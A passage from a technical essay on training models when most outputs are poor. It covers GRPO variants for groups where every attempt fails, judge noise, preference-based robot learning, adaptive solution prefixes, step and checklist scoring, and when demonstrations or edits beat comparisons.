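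Both methods address a problem that arises when outputs are good. As a model improves, its outputs become more alike, and a judge that scores them separately may give them all between 0.8 and 0.9. The closest test with poor outputs is one ArenaRL run that skipped the usual training on demonstrations. At first the model won none of its comparisons on one kind of travel task, but after 160 steps it won 71%. The result is encouraging, but there was no matching GRPO run, and the early attempts, though poor, may have been easy to rank.

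### Scoring failures without a judge

A developer can also learn from all-fail groups using information that training already produces. Feng and colleagues penalise confident mistakes more than hesitant ones. They start by treating the model's probability for an answer, π, divided by a number *D* that reflects the question's difficulty, as the probability that the answer is correct. A wrong answer then contributes log(1 − π/*D*) to the likelihood of the data, and working out how this changes with the policy's parameters gives a penalty of

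π / (*D* − π)

Long answers have tiny probabilities, so in practice π is the geometric average of the probabilities of the answer's words or word fragments. In an all-fail group, *D* is twice the largest π. If the answer the model is most confident in has a π of 0.9 and another has 0.6, *D* is 1.8 and the penalties are 1 and 0.5, before the method scales both down by the size of the group. The algorithm then subtracts the mean and makes the model less likely to repeat the wrong answer it was most confident in.

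In tests scored by a verifier, this raised accuracy on mathematics from 54.1% to 56.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 67.1% to 68.6% for Qwen 2.5 3B, averaged over two runs each. The method also changes the scores in mixed groups, but the researchers found strong improvements from all-fail groups alone. *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (2026) offers some support for the idea, reporting that a substantial share of wrong answers became much more likely during GRPO training of a 7-billion-parameter model. However, confidence doesn't measure how wrong an answer is. If the model's most probable answer contains one small slip and the others are nonsense, the penalty moves the model away from its best answer.

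Yang and colleagues instead reward exploration. They trained small Qwen models to do household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation that reports only success or failure. When every attempt in a group fails, their method scores each one by the share of its steps that led to something new within that attempt. An attempt with 20 such steps out of 50 scores 0.4, while one that keeps opening the same drawers and has only five out of 50 scores 0.1. The algorithm normalises these scores and multiplies the resulting advantages by 0.3. As soon as any attempt succeeds, the algorithm goes back to the ordinary scores.

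Adding the method to GRPO raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate from 72.8% to 74.5%, and adding it to a stronger group-relative method raised the rate from 86.7% to 92.2%. Using the exploration score even in groups with successes lowered GRPO's result to 68.3%, possibly because the model can discover less in a short, efficient success than in a long, aimless failure.

The exploration score doesn't reliably identify the better of two failed attempts. The researchers took 246 pairs of failed attempts and let the model continue each attempt for 25 more steps. The attempts with more discoveries succeeded 4.5% of the time and the others 3.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The method seems to work by getting the model out of repetitive behaviour.

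*TRCA* scores partial progress by judging individual steps against a written list of criteria. When every attempt fails, the model learns mainly from these step scores.

### When the ranking is only noise

A ranking always puts one attempt first, even if all of them are equally bad. Suppose a knockout tournament ranks the eight timetable programs, two of which run while six crash. If the judge ranks the two that run above the rest, they get advantages of 1.53 and 1.09. But the crashing programs in third and fourth place also get positive advantages, 0.65 and 0.22, although the judge may have had no reason to prefer them to the other four.

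Separate scores have the same problem when the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. Suppose eight equally useless programs should all score 10 out of 100, but a noisy judge gives two of them 11, two of them 9 and the rest 10. The standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are 1.41, −1.41 and 0. Replacing the scores of 11, 9 and 10 with 90, 10 and 50 would give the same advantages, so the algorithm makes as large an update for a one-point judging error as for a real difference of 40 points.

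Zhang, Chen and colleagues found signs of this when their judge scored the same attempts repeatedly. Its scores for a single attempt varied about as much as its scores across different attempts. Those attempts were near the top of the scale, but the same arithmetic applies near the bottom.

Random errors tend to cancel out over many groups, but they can still obscure the signal in any one training step. Suppose a batch has 100 groups whose contributions are equal in size, with 10 pointing in the same useful direction and 90 in random directions. The useful contributions add up to 10 units and the random ones to about √90, or 9.5.

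Yang and colleagues measured the damage by replacing their exploration scores with meaningless ones.

| Scores in all-fail groups | Success with a minimum spread | Success without one |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 92.2% | Not tested |
| Random numbers | 83.6% | 77.3% |
| Exploration scores, shuffled | 78.1% | 74.2% |
| None | – | 86.7% |

Using random numbers or shuffled scores was worse than making no update. A minimum-spread rule, which skips a group if its exploration scores are almost the same, reduced the harm from these meaningless scores, perhaps because fewer groups received them. The size of the updates may matter too. Multiplying the advantages from exploration scores by 0.5 instead of 0.3 lowered success to 78.3%, well below the result without those scores.

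The natural remedy for rankings is to allow ties. If the judge can call the six crashing timetable programs equal, they share the average of the last six places. If the two running programs also tie, each crashing program gets an advantage of −0.58 and each running program gets 1.73. An automatic check that passed the two running programs and failed the other six would give the same advantages. If all eight programs tie, there is no update.

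A developer can also declare a tie whenever repeated verdicts on a pair disagree. When the judge can't tell two outputs apart and picks at random, two verdicts still agree on a winner half the time. Requiring four verdicts to agree reduces this to one in eight. The rule also discards some correct verdicts. If a judge is right 75% of the time and its errors are independent, two verdicts agree on 62.5% of pairs, and 90% of those agreed verdicts are right.

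With numerical scores, the simplest protection is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. The noisy group then gets advantages of 1 point, while the group with real differences gets advantages of 40 points. Feng and colleagues do this in groups where every attempt fails, and also give those groups a quarter of the usual weight. This change can't help ArenaRL, because its rankings don't preserve the size of the gaps between attempts.

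None of these rules settles whether a failed attempt should ever get a positive advantage. *CoRPO* (2025) argues that it never should, because the model may learn to repeat wrong answers that are merely less bad than the rest. This risk is greatest when partial credit is unreliable, as when an AI judge gives a wrong proof marks for style. But in the timetable example, *CoRPO*'s rule would also prevent a program that runs but double-books a doctor from getting a positive advantage, which would discard the most useful difference in the group.

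A developer can decide how far to trust small gaps between scores by having the judge score some attempts twice. Suppose the scores in a group have a standard deviation of 5 points, and repeated scoring shows that noise alone has a standard deviation of 4. Variances add, so the true differences have a standard deviation of √(25 − 16), or 3 points, and account for 9/25, or 36%, of the variance. On average, an attempt that scores 10 points above the mean is about 3.6 points better than the mean. The developer can multiply the group's advantages by 0.36, but has to do so after any division by the standard deviation, which would otherwise cancel the correction.

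## Can the outputs or the task be changed so that feedback says more?

When a judge can't tell any of the outputs apart, the developer needs different ones. The developer can collect more varied behaviour and choose carefully which pairs to show people, or change the task so that some attempts succeed or at least get further than others.

### Exploring before anyone judges

In *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), a simulated robot explores before anyone judges it, so that its first clips don't all look alike. Lee and colleagues explain in *B-Pref* that an untrained robot visits few kinds of situation and does nothing coherent, so a teacher can't convey much by comparing its clips. The learner then needs a great many comparisons before it makes any progress.

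A small calculation shows how much variety matters. Suppose the latent quality of a clip is *w* times the distance the robot moves, and the learner has to discover the weight *w*. If two clips differ by *d* in distance, the Fisher information that one comparison provides about *w* is

information about *w* = π(1 − π)*d*²

where π is the chance that the judge prefers the clip with more movement. If *w* is 1, two clips that differ by 0.2 provide 0.01 units, while two that differ by 2 provide 0.42, about 42 times as much. The best difference is about 2.4, at which judges pick the better clip 92% of the time. Close pairs are best for measuring the gap between two particular outputs, as with the two bad essays, but this learner needs to know what makes any clip better than another.

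PEBBLE works as follows:

1. The robot earns a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. This step needs no judge.
2. A judge compares pairs of clips from the robot's experience, and the developer fits a reward model to the answers.
3. The robot trains on the reward model's scores. Whenever the reward model changes, the algorithm rescores all the robot's past experience.
4. The developer repeats steps 2 and 3.

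In the first step, the reward for a state is the logarithm of its distance to one of its nearest neighbours among the states visited so far. A state 0.1 units from that neighbour gives a reward of −2.3 and a state 1 unit away gives 0, so the robot gets more reward by trying new positions and speeds.

With a scripted teacher that knew the true reward, this exploration helped a four-legged robot learn to walk sooner and reach a higher final score. The researchers also gave feedback themselves to teach robots behaviours that are hard to specify with a formula. Exploration is only part of why PEBBLE does well. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues added the same exploration phase to an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method, and PEBBLE still did better on most tasks. Some of its advantage probably comes from reusing old experience.

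Exploring takes simulator time but no extra human effort, and it ends before the judging begins. But the novel behaviors it finds may have nothing to do with the task. For example, a robot could find hundreds of ways to lie on its back, and a person who wants it to walk might have no preference among them.

Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead steer exploration with the judgments collected so far. They train three reward models on the same comparisons and score each action by

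mean prediction + β × standard deviation of the predictions

Suppose all three models give one action 0.5, while they give another 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. The second action has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.24. With β at 0.5, it scores 0.52, so the robot chooses it. β shrinks during training, and at 0.1 the second action scores only 0.42, so the robot goes back to the first.

Adding this bonus to PEBBLE raised the final success rate from 94% to 99% at opening a drawer and from 80% to 90% at sweeping an object into a hole, each with 5,000 comparisons from a scripted teacher. With 2,500 comparisons, the success rate at unlocking a door rose from 64% to 80%. These are averages of five runs, and the door results varied so much between runs that chance could explain the difference.

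A developer may also have recordings of poor behaviour that nobody has scored. In 2024, Muslimani and Taylor proposed pre-training on such recordings so that the learner needs less human feedback later.

### Choosing which pairs to show

A developer with a varied store of clips still has to decide which pairs to show. A common method picks the pairs on which several reward models disagree. If three models give clip A a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of beating clip B, at least one of them has made a large error and can learn from it, whatever the judge answers. If all three models say 50%, the average prediction is the same, but the clips may be equally bad. Entropy-based selection uses a single model and picks the pairs whose predicted outcome is closest to 50%. It can't distinguish these two cases, which is a serious weakness when many failures look alike.

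Results with scripted teachers are mixed. In the *PEBBLE* experiments, choosing uncertain pairs helped the four-legged robot but not two other simulated robots. Lee and colleagues also found that, with 2,000 comparisons, pairs chosen by either disagreement or entropy worked better than random ones on the four-legged robot, even though more of them were ties under the simulated judge. Choosing pairs to cover as many kinds of behaviour as possible was slower than choosing at random and no better. Asking more of the questions early or late in training also made little difference. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues found that choosing pairs by disagreement made results worse on some tasks.

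The failures may occur because reward models can be uncertain about things that don't matter. A robot arm learning to open a door may produce many odd movements far from the handle, and comparing them won't help it find the handle. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore selects pairs with both high predicted reward and high uncertainty. The robot also uses uncertainty to plan its movements. Across ten manipulation tasks with a simulated judge, its average success rate over training was 76.1%. Switching off only the pair selection lowered this to 69.3%. On the door-opening task, entropy-based selection reduced success to 0.1%.

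Language models make it cheap to generate many outputs and label only a few. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, prove that with enough labels, the shortfall of a DPO-trained policy from the best achievable one is at most proportional to

(1/*n*) × trace(*I* Σ⁻¹)

where *n* is the number of labelled pairs, *I* measures how sensitive the policy is to each of its parameters, and Σ measures how much the compared outputs differ in ways that affect those parameters. (When some parameters can't be learned from comparisons, a generalised inverse replaces Σ⁻¹.) With a single feature, Σ is the average squared difference between the outputs. Doubling the typical difference then does as much as collecting four times as many labels, while comparing near-duplicates achieves very little. The theory assumes that the differences stay within fixed bounds, so it doesn't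 recommend comparing the best imaginable answer with gibberish.

Han and colleagues tested their selection rule on film reviews written by GPT-2-large, with a sentiment classifier supplying the reward. They generated eight responses to each of 175 prompts and labelled one pair per prompt. Selected pairs led to higher reward than arbitrary pairs for the same amount of change to the model. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, selection also helped Pythia-2.8B learn from an existing preference dataset. In simulations, choosing the outputs that the policy was most likely to produce worked poorly, and for a struggling policy those outputs may be the most common failures.

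*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee et al., 2026) found no consistent benefit from selecting pairs over choosing them at random when models of up to 7 billion parameters generated new responses throughout training. The selection method first chose the prompts on which the policy was least predictable, then the response pairs with the largest difference in DPO's implicit reward. Each cycle took about 20 times as long as with random pairs. The judges were reward models and versions of GPT-5.

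Selecting pairs most clearly helped Gemma-2B, the model most prone to collapse. Training on random pairs lowered its accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, because some runs went badly wrong. With selected pairs, the average changed by less than half a point. Oh and colleagues suggest that pre-trained language models already produce varied responses, so random pairs are usually informative enough. Selection probably helps more when most outputs are near-duplicates, but their study tested only one way of selecting pairs.

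The developer can also tell judges what to look at. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a robot that has learned from a person's demonstrations how to carry coffee. The person carefully kept the cup away from a laptop but paid little attention to its distance from people. The robot's algorithm detects this from the demonstrations. It keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards its estimate for distance from people, and assumes that irrelevant objects, such as an apple, have almost no effect. It then shows the person two movements that differ mainly in distance from people and asks them to focus on that difference.

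In simulation, the corrected starting estimate performed up to 30.8% better than standard selection when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a study with people, the corrected estimate and the explanations each significantly improved how well the robot recovered participants' preferences, and they worked better together. Similar instructions could help with failed programs, where a judge might overlook a difference in scheduling because both programs have the same ugly display. But the method first requires a person to give some demonstrations, and instructions that pointed to the wrong feature would be harmful.

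### Why middling difficulty works best

Changing the difficulty of the task can help group-relative training when every attempt gets the same score, though better pairs don't. If a fraction *p* of attempts succeed, right-or-wrong scores have a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when half succeed. In a group of eight attempts, training can contrast 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of a success with a failure if four succeed, but only seven if one succeeds.

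The peak is fairly flat, and at a 12.5% success rate the variance is still 44% of its maximum. GRPO divides scores by their standard deviation. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) shows that the size of the update then depends on √(*p*(1 − *p*)). By that measure, the update at a 12.5% success rate is 66% of the largest possible.

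Kim and colleagues also tested the effect of difficulty directly, with an automatic verifier. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 2,147 mathematics questions that it already answered correctly in more than 120 of 128 attempts. Its average score on five benchmarks rose only from 40.6% to 40.7%. Training it instead on 2,147 questions that it answered correctly about half the time raised the average to 44.0%. The second set came from a harder collection, so the questions may have differed in other ways.

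Selecting tasks by difficulty doesn't teach a model to solve the hardest ones. Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, removed the problems that a small model never solved and trained it on the rest. Accuracy on new hard problems was 30.8%, almost the same as the 30.1% for ordinary GRPO. This is unsurprising, because the removed problems had produced no updates anyway. To learn from those problems, the model needs easier versions of them.

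### Starting near the goal

A *reverse curriculum* makes a task easier by starting the learner close to success and gradually moving the starting point back. A robot learning to put a key in a lock and turn it might begin with the key already in the lock. Once it can turn the key, it starts with the key just outside the lock, and later with the key on the table.

In the earlier ten-step task, the model has a 50% chance of getting each step right, so it succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts. If it starts at the last step instead, it succeeds half the time and soon improves. Once practice has raised its success at that step to 95%, it can start one step earlier and succeed 0.5 × 0.95 = 47.5% of the time. When it starts from the beginning, with nine steps practised to 95% and one new, it succeeds 0.5 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 32% of the time. At every stage, therefore, a group of eight attempts has at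 least a 95% chance of containing a success.

The person or developer has to supply the intermediate starting points. Doing so is easy in a simulator that can place the key anywhere, but harder with a physical robot. For a reasoning problem, the starting points can come from a worked solution. Beliaev describes an earlier method for language models, R3 (2024), that starts the model near the end of a demonstration and then moves the starting point backwards.

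The calculation also assumes that practising the last steps doesn't make the learner worse at the earlier ones, and that the learner reaches the last steps in the same way as the demonstration did. A robot that always starts practice with the key perfectly aligned may fail when it has to align the key itself.

### Supplying part of a solution

Beliaev's method, AdaPrefix-GRPO, gives the model the first part of a worked solution, called a *prefix*, and has it write the rest. A longer prefix makes the problem easier, so the method adjusts the prefix length throughout training to keep the success rate near 50%. The model learns only from the text it writes itself, so it isn't trained to imitate the supplied solution.

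Every ten training steps, the method compares the two latest settings. If ρ is the share of the solution supplied and *k* is the smoothed success rate, the new share is

ρ(next) = ρ(now) + (0.5 − *k*(now)) × [ρ(now) − ρ(before)] / [*k*(now) − *k*(before)]

This draws a straight line through the two latest results and finds where it crosses 50%. The method limits each change to 0.05.

Suppose the model succeeded 72% of the time when given 65% of each solution, and 66% of the time when given 60%. The fraction on the right is −0.05/−0.06 = 0.83, so the formula gives a change of (0.5 − 0.66) × 0.83 = −0.13, which would reduce the prefix to about 47% of the solution. The change is limited to 0.05, so the new prefix is 55%. If success now falls to 60%, the formula again gives 47% and the prefix shrinks to 50%. In practice the model is also improving, so the right length keeps falling.

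An average success rate of 50% could mean that the model always solves half the problems and never solves the others, in which case no group would produce an update. The method therefore makes prefixes up to 15 percentage points longer for harder problems and up to 15 points shorter for easier ones. If the average prefix is 55% of a solution, the hardest problems come with 70% and the easiest with 40%. The method gradually withdraws all the prefixes in the last fifth of training.

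Beliaev trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 6,800 hard mathematics problems and scored its answers with an automatic verifier. All the trained models in the table used the same amount of training compute, and none received any part of a solution during testing.

| Training | MATH-500 | New hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 22.8% |
| GRPO, 8 attempts per problem | 63.7% | 30.1% |
| GRPO, 16 attempts per problem | 64.2% | 31.7% |
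| Imitating solutions, then GRPO | 64.7% | 33.1% |
| Prefixes of fixed length | 65.4% | 36.2% |
| Adjusted prefixes | 70.1% | 48.2% |

Access to worked solutions doesn't explain the whole gain, because imitation and fixed prefixes used the same solutions. As the model improves, fixed prefixes reveal too much, until the model solves most problems either every time or still not at all. The adjusted method also allowed more practice, because its model wrote only the rest of each solution and could go through the problems about twice with the computation GRPO needed for one pass. However, GRPO still did far worse when Beliaev gave it as many training steps and therefore more computation. The computation budget excludes measuring each problem's difficulty beforehand.

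The model kept its gains when the help was removed. After training, it solved about 17% of the problems it had previously failed in all 16 attempts, unaided and at the first attempt. Even when Beliaev never withdrew the prefixes during training, the model reached 44.8% on new problems without them. The skills it practised on the later parts of solutions seem to have also helped it solve problems from the start. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, gained most. Its accuracy on new hard problems was 41.8%, up from 19.6% under GRPO, while Qwen3-4B reached 64.1%, up from 54.9%.

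Beliaev also tried other target success rates.

| Target success rate | Variance of scores | Accuracy on new hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 0.109 | 41.9% |
| 25% | 0.188 | 44.7% |
| 37.5% | 0.234 | 46.5% |
| 50% | 0.250 | 48.2% |
| 62.5% | 0.234 | 46.7% |
| 75% | 0.188 | 45.1% |
| 87.5% | 0.109 | 43.8% |

Accuracy rises and falls with the variance, as the theory predicts. Most rows come from a single run with an uncertainty of about 3 points, so the experiment can't distinguish a 50% target from nearby ones. Even the worst target did much better than plain GRPO, which suggests that getting some successes matters more than hitting 50% exactly.

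The method needs a correct solution to every training problem, so it can't be used on tasks that no person or model can do. Beliaev used solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. The method also needs a reliable verifier, and Beliaev tested it only on mathematics. There may be no single path to a good essay or timetable program, and a person who supplies half an essay has already made many of the choices that the model was supposed to learn to make.

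Kim and colleagues do the reverse for problems that have become too easy. They take the opening of a rare wrong solution and ask the model to continue from there, choosing a length at which it recovers about half the time. Training this way on 2,147 nearly solved questions, which had been useless in ordinary training, raised the benchmark average from 40.6% to 44.5%. Aiming for 25% or 75% success worked nearly as well. This gain also held without the prefixes, since the tests started from the original questions. The model became better at recovering from early mistakes but slightly worse at continuing from correct early reasoning. The only extra material was the model's own wrong answers, so this is an easy way to use bad outputs, but only once the model can already solve the problem.

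### Dividing the task into parts

Some tasks are hard for the judge as well as the model. To compare two summaries of a novel, a person would normally have to read the novel. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this by dividing the task. A version of GPT-3 summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary was left. People wrote example summaries for these smaller tasks and compared the model's attempts.

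Suppose a novel has 100,000 words and each summary is a tenth as long as its source. The model first summarizes each of 100 passages of 1,000 words. It then summarizes those summaries in groups of ten, which gives ten summaries that each cover a tenth of the book, and finally summarizes those ten into one. Each of the 111 tasks has a source of about 1,000 words, so a person can compare two attempts at a task after reading about 1,200 words instead of the whole book.

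People who had read the books judged that the final summaries matched human-written ones in quality for only about 5% of books. Many of the summaries read more like lists of events than coherent accounts. Dividing a task can cause this, because nobody judging a single passage can tell whether a small detail will matter 300 pages later. Losses also accumulate, so if each level keeps 90% of what matters, three levels keep about 73%.

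The finished system still summarised each book in pieces, whereas the model in the mathematics experiments had to work without the help of its prefixes. The book experiment therefore doesn't show that the model learned to summarise a whole book in one go, though that may not matter to a user who only wants the summary.

### Scoring steps and checklists

A developer can also keep the task whole and have people judge each step. In the ten-step example, suppose the model's skill *q* sets its chance of success at every step, and that chance is currently 50%. A verdict on the whole attempt is almost always "failed" and gives 0.024 units of information about *q*. If a judge marks all ten steps separately, each mark gives 0.25 units, for a total of 2.5. Marking the steps of one attempt gives about as much information as 100 verdicts on whole attempts.

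In many tasks, the steps after an early mistake make no sense. A judge who stops at the first mistake marks only two steps on average, but still provides about 0.5 units, 20 times as much as the overall verdict does. The marks also show where the attempt went wrong, so training can discourage the faulty step without discouraging the correct ones before it.

For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), people marked about 800,000 steps in a model's mathematics solutions, stopping at the first error in each. A reward model trained on these marks chose a correct solution from a large set of attempts on 78.2% of test problems, compared with 72.4% for one trained only on whether final answers were correct. The reward model was still needed to choose among the attempts. The experiment didn't test whether the model that wrote the solutions would itself improve and keep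 the improvement without the reward model.

In 2026, automatic checks often provide such step scores, as in *Multi-step SWE*. For work without automatic checks, a person can write a list of criteria for an AI judge to apply, as in *TRCA*. The person then writes one list per task or type of task instead of judging every attempt.

A checklist for the timetable programs might cover whether the program starts, prints a timetable, includes every appointment, and keeps each doctor in one room at a time. The six programs that crash score 0 out of 4. The two that run but double-book a doctor score 3, provided they include every appointment. The checklist separates the two groups, which the 1-to-5 ratings did not, and shows the learner what is still missing.

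However, an output can meet most of the criteria without doing the task. A program that prints an empty timetable also scores 3 out of 4, because it starts, prints something and never double-books a doctor. The person who writes the list can fix this by giving credit for avoiding double bookings only if the program includes the appointments. Trying the list on a few deliberately useless outputs before training also helps.

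Even accurate checklist scores can favour the wrong policy. Suppose a cautious policy satisfies 80% of the criteria on every attempt but never completes the task, while a bolder one completes the task half the time and satisfies 40% of the criteria otherwise. The bolder policy's average score is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40% = 70%, so training on the checklist alone would favour the policy that never completes the task. Adding a bonus for completing the task reverses the order if the bonus is worth more than 20 percentage points, because the bolder policy receives it half the time.

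To find out whether the gain still appears when work is judged without the checklist, a developer can train one model with the checklist and another on overall verdicts, using the same number of attempts for each. People who haven't seen the checklist can then judge whether each model's finished work is acceptable.

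## When are demonstrations, corrections and written comments worth more than judgments?

A judgment can only favour something the model has already produced. If a model writes a good timetable program once in a million attempts, a developer who collects 10,000 attempts has a 1% chance of getting a good one. An even chance would require about 693,000 attempts, and checking them at a minute each would take more than 11,000 hours. A competent programmer could instead write a good program as a demonstration.

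Judgments can still work if some failures are visibly closer to success than others. Suppose a good program depends on 20 separate design choices and the model gets each one right half the time. It gets all 20 right once in 2²⁰ attempts, or about one in a million. If a judge can see which of two programs has more right choices, the winners average 11.25 right choices, compared with 10 across all programs. If the model learns to make each choice as well as the winners do, its chance of a good program rises to about one in 100,000. After five such rounds, it is about 1%. But if the judge can see only whether a program works, nearly every pair is a tie and the chance stays at about one in a million.

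A demonstration shows all 20 choices at once, which provides 20 bits of information, while a comparison provides at most one. If imitation raised the model's success rate to 90% per choice, 12% of its programs would be good. A group of eight attempts would then contain at least one good program 65% of the time, which raters could favour over the failures.

### Games that comparisons alone did not solve

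*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined demonstrations with judgments on nine video games. An expert game tester played three to nine episodes of each game. The learner first imitated the recordings, then trained on a reward model fitted to up to 6,800 comparisons of short clips. In most runs, a simulated judge that knew the game score made the comparisons.

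In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the learner made no progress from comparisons alone. Points are rare in both games, so in many of the pairs neither clip earned any and the simulated judge called a tie. With demonstrations, the learner reached parts of the games where clips differed in points.

| Game | Expert's average score | Comparisons alone | Demonstrations and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
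| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |

The expert's five demonstration episodes of Montezuma's Revenge last about 20 minutes, while 6,800 comparisons take about nine hours at the researchers' rate of 750 an hour. Across the games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. In the games that depended on demonstrations, a fifth of the recordings, usually a single episode, helped significantly.

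Demonstrations also provided comparisons that needed no judge. The researchers paired each of the learner's early clips with a clip of the expert and labelled the expert's clip as better. The combined results in the table include these automatic labels, which helped in the games that were hardest to explore. In Private Eye, adding comparisons to imitation was very harmful without these automatic labels.

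The expert's skill limited the benefit of the demonstrations. In Enduro the learner did better without them, because the expert played worse than the learner eventually did. In Breakout the expert never tunnelled behind the wall, which is the best strategy, and automatically labelling the expert's clips as preferred lowered the score. In Pong, however, the learner far outscored the expert, which it would be unlikely to do by imitation alone.

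Even with demonstrations, human judges were less successful than the simulated judge in some games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the human judge punished deaths, which the game score does not, and the learner became passive. Human judges also made mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons, and Montezuma's Revenge was especially sensitive to errors.

### Demonstrations first, comparisons later

OpenAI used the same order for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how contractors first wrote demonstrations and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and most of these outputs came from models that had already learned from demonstrations. Finally, the researchers used a reward model to train on another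 31,000 prompts, which needed no human labels. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) measured when preference pairs become a better use of a data budget than demonstrations. They trained base models of up to 8 billion parameters on 100 to 20,000 examples, varying the split between demonstrations and preference pairs. The examples came partly from people and partly from GPT-4o. GPT-4o also judged the trained models' summaries and helpfulness, while automatic checks scored mathematics and instruction following.

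With fewer than about 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. Above that, the best share of preference pairs grew with the number of examples. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did as well as 20,000 examples, three-quarters of them demonstrations.

Training without demonstrations worked badly, especially in mathematics. The base model often answered with a single word or phrase, even when told to reason step by step, and 10,000 preference pairs hardly improved its accuracy. Replacing a tenth of those pairs with demonstrations taught it the format and substantially raised its score. The researchers suggest that preference pairs alone helped so little because DPO penalises large departures from the starting model, such as step-by-step reasoning.

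The threshold of 1,000 is a number of examples, regardless of how long each takes to produce. Raghavendra and colleagues cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human demonstration and $0.67 for a human comparison, so for short answers the two cost about the same. For a timetable program, writing a demonstration might take a day and comparing two attempts five minutes, so one demonstration would take as long as about 100 comparisons. The study's preference pairs came from existing datasets or other models rather than from the trained model's own failures, so a developer whose model produces only bad outputs may need more demonstrations before comparisons become useful.

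Simulations of robot navigation give the same order. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) models a demonstration as a choice among all possible behaviours and a comparison as a choice between two. In its experiments, the simulated person never made mistakes. Demonstrations were the most informative feedback at first, when the learner knew little about the goal, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning.

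### When people can judge but not do

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds that demonstrations are most informative when people are highly reliable, but comparisons gain an advantage when people make more mistakes.

A small example shows why. Suppose a task has 1,000 possible outputs. One is good, with a latent quality of 5, and the rest have a quality of 0. A person's chance of choosing an output is proportional to the exponential of its quality, as in the Bradley-Terry model. When comparing the good output with one of the others, the person picks it 99.3% of the time. When choosing freely among all 1,000, the person produces it only

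exp(5) / (exp(5) + 999) ≈ 13%

of the time, because there are so many ways to go wrong. If its quality is 10, this rises to 96%. A developer can estimate which case applies by asking a few people to do the task and having others check the results.

A learner trained on judgments can also become better than its teacher. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes a test in which trainers both played a game and gave feedback to a learner, and the learner ended up playing better than they did. Imitation moves a model towards the level of the examples, so it can make the model worse if the examples are weaker than the model's own work.

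People can sometimes demonstrate part of a task they can't do completely. The same survey describes a method in which the trainer chooses the next goal, such as reaching a ladder, and the learner learns the movements by trial and error. On Montezuma's Revenge, this method required much less data than ordinary imitation.

### Editing a poor output

A person who can't easily write a good output from scratch may be able to improve a bad one. If a timetable program runs but double-books a doctor, a programmer could add the missing check. The edited program is a new example for the model to imitate. It can also be paired with the original as preference data, with the edit as the chosen response.

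According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), when Meta collected preference data for Llama 3's image tasks, annotators compared responses from two models and could then correct inaccuracies in the one they had chosen. Meta made editing optional because it improves quality but reduces the number of comparisons people can make. Meta also created pairs by having a language model introduce errors into good responses and treating the versions with errors as rejected.

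Whether a model should imitate the edits depends on how thorough they are. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound for editors who turn any draft into the ideal output with probability at least γ. Under the paper's assumptions, editing reduces the gap between the model's probability distribution over outputs and the ideal distribution to at most 1 − γ times its original size. If γ is 20%, perfect imitation of the edits could leave 80% of the gap. Ten rounds of editing and retraining would reduce it to at most 11% of the original gap.

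In a test of this, the editor was a language model, Qwen 3 32B, with a hidden list of preferences for each kind of text, such as brevity or a question-and-answer format. A thorough editor applied the whole list, while a partial editor applied only some of it each time. Llama 3.1 8B learned from 20,000 edited summaries. The measure of success was how much the thorough editor still changed its new summaries, relative to their length.

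| Training | After learning from thorough edits | After learning from partial edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Imitate the edits | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Prefer edits to originals (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Both | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Imitating partial edits barely helped, as the theory predicts. DPO did better with partial edits but made the model worse with thorough ones. It also often led to endlessly repeated text, which the researchers trimmed before scoring. Combining imitation with DPO worked best by far, except on emails, where DPO alone did at least as well. The imitation term may have prevented likelihood displacement, a particular risk here because an edit usually resembles its original. These edits mostly changed style, so the experiment doesn't show how well models learn from repairs to a broken program.

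Real edits can also contain information that was missing from the model's inputs. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied doctors' edits to AI-drafted notes from 30,000 patient visits. Using language models to analyse the edits, they estimated that more than 45% of edited notes contained additions that the model's inputs did not support. For instance, a doctor might add a recent test result, and a model that imitates such edits may learn to invent test results.

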